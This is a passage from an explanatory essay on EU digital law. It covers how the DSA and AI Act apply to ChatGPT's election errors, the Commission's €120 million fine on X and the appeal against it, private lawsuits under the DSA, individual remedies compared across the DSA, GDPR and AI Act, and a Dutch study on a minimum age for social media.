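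From January 2027, OpenAI will therefore have to include this kind of error in its risk assessment and take reasonable measures against it. It could show the electoral authority's page when users ask about voting, or test ChatGPT's answers before each national election. The election guidelines already advise services with generative AI to rely on official sources and warn users about mistakes. OpenAI could breach the DSA by failing to look for a recurring error or failing to act on it, but not by giving one wrong answer.

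The social network has different duties. It is liable for the post only if the content is illegal and the network knows about it, and a sincere mistake about a date will often be legal. French election law, for instance, targets inaccurate claims that people spread deliberately, or in an artificial or automated and massive way. A very large platform must also address the effect of such posts on elections, for example by linking to the correct date. The DSA's measure on marking deepfakes would not help, because it covers deceptive images, audio and video, not text.

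The two laws leave several gaps. If ChatGPT gives the wrong polling date without searching, OpenAI could argue, on the narrow reading of the designation, that the DSA's strictest duties do not apply. A local news site could repeat the error with its own chatbot built on the same model. With fewer than 45 million users, the site would have no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risk, and the AI Act would require little beyond transparency. The voter who missed the election has no clear remedy. The DSA allows compensation for damage from a breach of its duties, but a wrong answer is not necessarily a breach, and the GDPR's accuracy rule does not apply because a polling date is not personal data.

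### Should AI Act documents feed into DSA assessments?

Çetin and Stanusch of AI Forensics propose that AI Act documentation should feed into DSA risk assessments. The case for this is strongest when different companies run the model and the service. A search engine that uses another company's model may know how often its product gives wrong answers without knowing what tests the developer ran or what weaknesses the developer found. The AI Act requires the developer to pass on some technical information, but not its full assessment of systemic risks.

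In June 2026, two months before the designation, Çetin spoke at the DSA Observatory's online event on generative AI with the legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer and the researcher John Albert, who was studying how platforms describe generative AI in their risk assessments. The organisers wanted to examine the limits of a "platform-centric" approach and listed the possible designation of ChatGPT among the topics. Van Hoboken did not speak at the event, and neither the proposal nor the discussion is evidence of his position.

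The main objection is that companies would have to do the same work twice, which recital 118 is meant to prevent. The Commission has also made simplification a priority. In *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), which examines how the DSA interacts with other EU laws, it ruled out reopening the DSA but said the report should help identify areas for further reflection as part of that effort. The Wikipedia project's final recommendations raise a related concern that yearly assessments and audits may be too burdensome for low-risk, non-profit services.

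The extra burden on OpenAI would be small because it already holds both sets of documents. A small non-profit that uses someone else's model would have more reason to complain, and the rule could exempt services that use AI only in minor ways. Requiring the model's developer to supply a standard summary would also take less work than having every service investigate the model.

The objection from free expression is more serious. A regulator with detailed evidence of how a model answers political questions can more easily press the provider to change answers that are lawful but unwelcome. American officials already accuse the EU of using the DSA for censorship. But Fahy and colleagues conclude from American pressure on Wikipedia that platform regulation needs clear procedures laid down by law and an independent regulator. The Commission, the DSA's main enforcer, is also a political body, so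 it is not fully independent.

Sharing documentation does not itself restrict speech, however. What the Commission asks providers to do with the results could. Requiring them to check polling dates against official sources is easy to defend, since there is a correct answer and voters need it. It would be much harder to reconcile the Strasbourg case law with a requirement to make a chatbot's account of migration or a war less "misleading", yet the DSA uses the same broad terms for both requirements.

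### The infrastructure behind the model

Better documentation would still leave out a form of power that van Hoboken has written about more recently. *The Many Shades of Clouds*, which IViR listed in March 2026, is about cloud computing, the rented servers and software on which much of the digital economy runs. It argues that law overlooks the power this infrastructure gives to those who control it.

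The argument exposes a weakness in both definitions of systemic risk when it is applied to general-purpose AI. The DSA's definition depends on how many users a service has, and the AI Act's depends mainly on a model's capabilities and training computation. Neither threshold measures who owns the data centres, or how easily a company that builds on a model could switch suppliers. A cloud provider could therefore have great influence over which AI services are available, and on what terms, without running a very large platform or developing a model. Competition law and the Digital Markets Act may cover some of that influence, but an assessment of ChatGPT's effect on an election would not.

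## The fine on X and the minimum-age study: enforcement and advice to governments

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. It was the first time the Commission had formally found a company in breach of the DSA. Van Hoboken discussed the fine two days later on a Tech Policy Press podcast, Hendrix's *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X* (2025). His written work on enforcement includes an article on private lawsuits under the DSA and a study of a minimum age for social media, both co-written and published in 2026.

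### What X did wrong

The first breach concerned X's blue checkmark. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that anyone could buy one without X verifying who they were. The Commission treated this as deceptive design, which Article 25 of the DSA forbids, because the badge made it easier to deceive and defraud users.

The other two breaches concerned transparency. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they run. Keller (2025) reports in *The EU's Fine Against X is Not About Speech or 'Censorship'* that investigators found X's archive did not show who had paid for an advertisement or what it contained. X also prohibited researchers from automatically collecting public posts, although Article 40(12) entitles qualifying researchers to public data. Researchers have had trouble with other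 requests too. In a post for the DSA Observatory, Oliver Marsh of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch describes how asking for data under the DSA turned into a full-time fight about compliance.

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the badge, and 90 to deal with the archive and data access. According to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 but did not drop the fine.

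### The American reaction and the appeal

Musk called for the EU to be abolished the day after the decision, and American officials have described the DSA as online censorship. Keller, who directs a platform regulation programme at Stanford, rejects that description of the fine. None of the three charges depended on what anyone had posted, and she compares X's use of the badge to a grocer claiming to have checked produce for worms after he has stopped checking. She is more cautious about the Commission's other investigations of X, which concern illegal content and the fact-checking feature Community Notes. Those could raise real questions about free expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

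Elon Musk, X and the holding company of Musk's AI developer xAI each took the Commission to court on 16 February 2026, as Heise reports in *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. These are the first challenges to a DSA fine. In September, the American government asked the EU's General Court for permission to intervene in support of X and Musk.

In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice bases its request mostly on jurisdiction rather than speech. It objects that the Commission looked beyond the company running X to Musk as a private individual and to his unrelated businesses. The Commission had based the fine on the turnover of the "single economic unit" that Musk controls, or alternatively on that of X's holding company. According to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against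 X* (2026), a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend its position in court.

The argument about corporate structure could matter more in the long run than the €120 million fine. The DSA caps fines at a share of the provider's worldwide turnover, so the cap is far higher if "provider" means everything one owner controls. That reading would affect any group that runs both a large platform and an AI developer.

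### Taking a platform to court

The Commission took two years to decide a case about fairly plain rules, and it can pursue only a few companies at a time. *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Leerssen, van Duin and van Hoboken, 2026) examines what individuals and organisations can achieve by suing platforms themselves. The three also wrote a report on the subject with Iris Toepoel, *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*.

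A claimant can rely on a DSA duty in two ways. Some provisions are clear and unconditional enough to have "direct effect", meaning a national court can apply them to the dispute as they stand. For other provisions, the claimant has to sue under national contract or tort law and use the DSA breach to support that claim. Depending on the case, the claimant may be a user, a group of users or an organisation acting for them, and may seek damages or an order that the platform change its conduct.

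In the report, Leerssen and colleagues rate four duties by how well they support a lawsuit:

- Article 14 requires platforms to respect users' fundamental rights when they apply their own content rules. It is among the clearest grounds for a direct claim, for instance by someone whose posts a platform wrongly removed.
- Article 25, on deceptive design, is also a strong candidate. The difficulties are showing that the claimant has standing and separating the claim from data protection and consumer law.
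- Article 40(12), on public data, gives researchers a strong basis, but it is unsettled what procedural conditions they must meet before they can sue.
- Article 35, on reducing systemic risks, is less likely to have direct effect. Courts may still take it into account in a contract or tort case, and people can claim damages after a regulator has found a breach.

X broke two of the three duties that the report describes as most suitable for lawsuits. A user who lost money to an impostor who had bought a badge could therefore use the Commission's decision to claim damages, but would still have to prove that the badge caused the loss. Researchers would more likely want a court order giving them access. Keller mentions a German lawsuit against X over the same obstacles.

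National procedural law still governs much of this, and which country's courts have jurisdiction depends on the facts. Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech is seeing lawsuits stack up over EU digital rules*, points out that national courts can force quick changes in their own country but may create inconsistent duties across the EU. In a Dutch case that shows both effects, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting choice of a feed without profiling. Bits of Freedom, the organisation van Hoboken once chaired, brought the case.

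Private lawsuits look less promising for generative AI, because the main DSA duties on a service such as ChatGPT concern systemic risk. A voter who receives a wrong polling date could hardly ask a judge to order a particular safeguard, so the Commission would have to act first.

In 2020, before the EU adopted the DSA, Van Hoboken and eight colleagues completed a study for the WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, on a facility for people who want unlawful online content removed fast. The University of Amsterdam also lists a 2022 book chapter on effective remedies by six of the nine. Under the DSA, people seeking removal can now notify hosts and turn to out-of-court dispute bodies. Those bodies cannot issue binding decisions, so someone whose intimate photos are spreading may still need an urgent court order.

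### What an individual can do under each law

The following comparison is based on the three laws and is not van Hoboken's.

| | DSA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator | Article 53, to the national coordinator for digital services | Article 77, to a data protection authority, which must report the outcome | Article 85, to a market surveillance authority, which takes it into account in its work |
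| Court case against the company | Possible for some duties, or through contract or tort law | Article 79, an explicit right, including in the courts where the person lives | No explicit right |
| Compensation | Article 54 | Article 82, including for non-material damage | None |
| Explanation | Article 17, reasons for restricting content or an account | Article 15, the logic behind certain automated decisions | Article 86, the role of a high-risk AI system in a decision |
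| Help from organisations | Articles 86 and 90 | Article 80 | Article 110, collective actions for consumers |

The GDPR is the most useful of the three for most people. It gives them a right to sue that does not depend on whether a particular duty has direct effect, and Article 81 deals with overlapping cases in different countries. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that claimants must prove actual damage, though the damage need not be serious.

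Article 85 of the AI Act is much weaker. It lets anyone complain, even if they are not personally affected, but does not require the authority to decide the individual case. Article 86 offers more by giving people a right to a clear explanation of a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, if the deployer made it using the output of a listed high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

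If a company rejects a job applicant after a recruitment system gives her a low score, the DSA doesn't apply because the company isn't acting as an intermediary. Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle her to an explanation but not to money or a new decision. The Act would mainly help her by providing evidence for claims under other laws. She could use the explanation in a GDPR claim about automated decisions if it shows that nobody seriously reviewed the score, or in a discrimination case if it shows that the system marked down women.

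Content moderation is not a listed high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 86 does not help a user whose account a platform has restricted. The user can rely on the DSA and the GDPR instead. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used both after X limited the visibility of his account, and Amsterdam judges ruled for him under each law in July 2024.

The EU has not filled the gap in compensation. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. New product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover defective software but mainly compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help the job applicant.

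### Who enforces the AI Act

Individuals can do little under the AI Act, so its effect depends heavily on regulators. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts, member states must give the task to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies.

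This split would be awkward when one company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Article 75 of the 2024 text therefore gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for such systems and also puts it in charge of AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement and border control.

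The Omnibus also delays the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission first wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates in May 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A welfare-fraud system like SyRI would therefore not be subject to the Act's main safeguards until December 2027. The proposed changes to the GDPR are in a separate part of the package.

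Centralisation has an obvious advantage for services such as ChatGPT, since the Commission also enforces the DSA against them, but it does not guarantee that the officials working on each law will cooperate. Çetin and Stanusch, the guest authors who want AI Act documents to be used in DSA assessments, see the Omnibus's coordination provisions as progress but also call for joint reviews. Centralisation also gives more power to the Commission, which is under heavy American pressure over its enforcement.

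Grok, the chatbot built into X, shows why new rules may matter less than enforcement. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse resulted. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had, and she treats the Commission's DSA investigation of Grok as the test. The ban makes it easier to act against an app whose only purpose is to undress people, but the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risk from Grok.

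IViR's list of van Hoboken's recent publications has no title on AI Act supervision or the Omnibus. His study of a minimum age for social media mentions the Omnibus in passing and answers Vergnolle's question more fully, but for a different set of rules.

### The minimum-age study

The Dutch coalition agreement of January 2026 promised an enforceable European minimum age of 15 for social media, "as long as social media are not sufficiently safe". The interior ministry funded research into how the law could achieve this. Leerssen and van Hoboken (2026) begin *A Minimum Age for Social Media* with the rules already in force. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Platforms must also enforce the minimum age in their own terms, usually 13, and in the Netherlands the GDPR appears to require parental consent for users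 under 16 in most cases.

They then weigh three routes. The first, enforcing these rules, would keep restrictions proportionate, because the Commission could demand a higher minimum age for an unsafe service and leave safer ones alone. But it would be slow, because the Commission would have to prove its case service by service and platforms could challenge each assessment. The current rules also do not allow one age limit for all social media.

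A national law is the second route, but the DSA leaves little room for one. In 2023, France adopted a law that required platforms to refuse children under 15 without parental consent. The Commission objected that the DSA already covered the subject, and the law never took effect. In March 2026, the French Senate tried instead to forbid children to use harmful services, a ban the Commission can require platforms to enforce under the DSA. Leerssen and van Hoboken think the Netherlands could do something similar, without penalties for children.

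Leerssen and van Hoboken see an unexpected benefit in this approach. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR's rule on parental consent, while the Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. If Dutch law contained its own consent rule, the Commission could enforce that rule as well. But the Commission's guidelines seem to tie national age limits to strict age verification, which they consider too great an intrusion on fundamental rights.

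The third route is to change EU law, preferably by amending the DSA through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission is preparing. An amendment could make it easier for the Commission to prove that a service needs an age limit. Leerssen and van Hoboken set aside a completely new law, partly because it would conflict with the Omnibus's aim of simplifying digital rules.

They conclude that there is "no lack of relevant legislation" and that enforcement should come first. If the government does legislate, they suggest considering a two-step age limit, with no access under 13 and a safer version of the service from 13 to 15. A single cut-off would give platforms less reason to protect the children who get in anyway.

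Australia introduced a minimum age of 16 in December 2025, and its experience gives them grounds for caution. Platforms there removed or deactivated about 4.6 million accounts within days, yet surveys found that 60% to 70% of under-age teenagers were still active. One working paper put the figure at 63.8% for 14- and 15-year-olds, compared with about 87% before the law. Parents and children closed many of the accounts themselves, which suggests the law works partly by changing what families consider normal.

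Leerssen and van Hoboken reject compulsory age verification for every user because it would make all adults prove their age and could exclude vulnerable people. Teenagers could still get round it with a VPN or an adult's help. Estimating age from behaviour or a face scan is less reliable and can be just as intrusive. Face scans also use AI, so some of these tools might be high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act, depending on whether it treats age as a protected characteristic.

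The case for enforcement first is legally persuasive but leaves the ministry with little to do. As Leerssen and van Hoboken acknowledge, the Dutch government cannot direct the Commission or the independent national regulators. The ministry could mostly just inform parents and help them set up parental controls, for example through schools and libraries. Enforcement may also be slow. The fine on X took two years for breaches that Keller calls flagrant, so a dispute over whether a particular feed is safe for 14-year-olds could take longer. This strengthens the case for the smaller amendment that would ease the burden of proof.

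The Dutch government has restated its aim of a European minimum age of 15 with privacy-friendly verification, but it did so in an answer to parliament about digital identity wallets, not in response to the study.

The study's recommendations do not mention AI chatbots, and its proposed definition of social media would probably exclude them. Leerssen and van Hoboken take this definition from the Digital Markets Act, which refers to platforms where users connect with each other, share content and discover other users. ChatGPT mainly lets one person talk to a machine. Children would be barred from a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X, only because they were barred from the network. The study recommends that the government be able to extend the list of services without amending the law, so it could add chatbots later.

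Existing law has a similar gap. Article 28 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, not to search engines such as ChatGPT. OpenAI must cover minors in its systemic-risk assessment, and the AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, but neither rule sets a minimum age.
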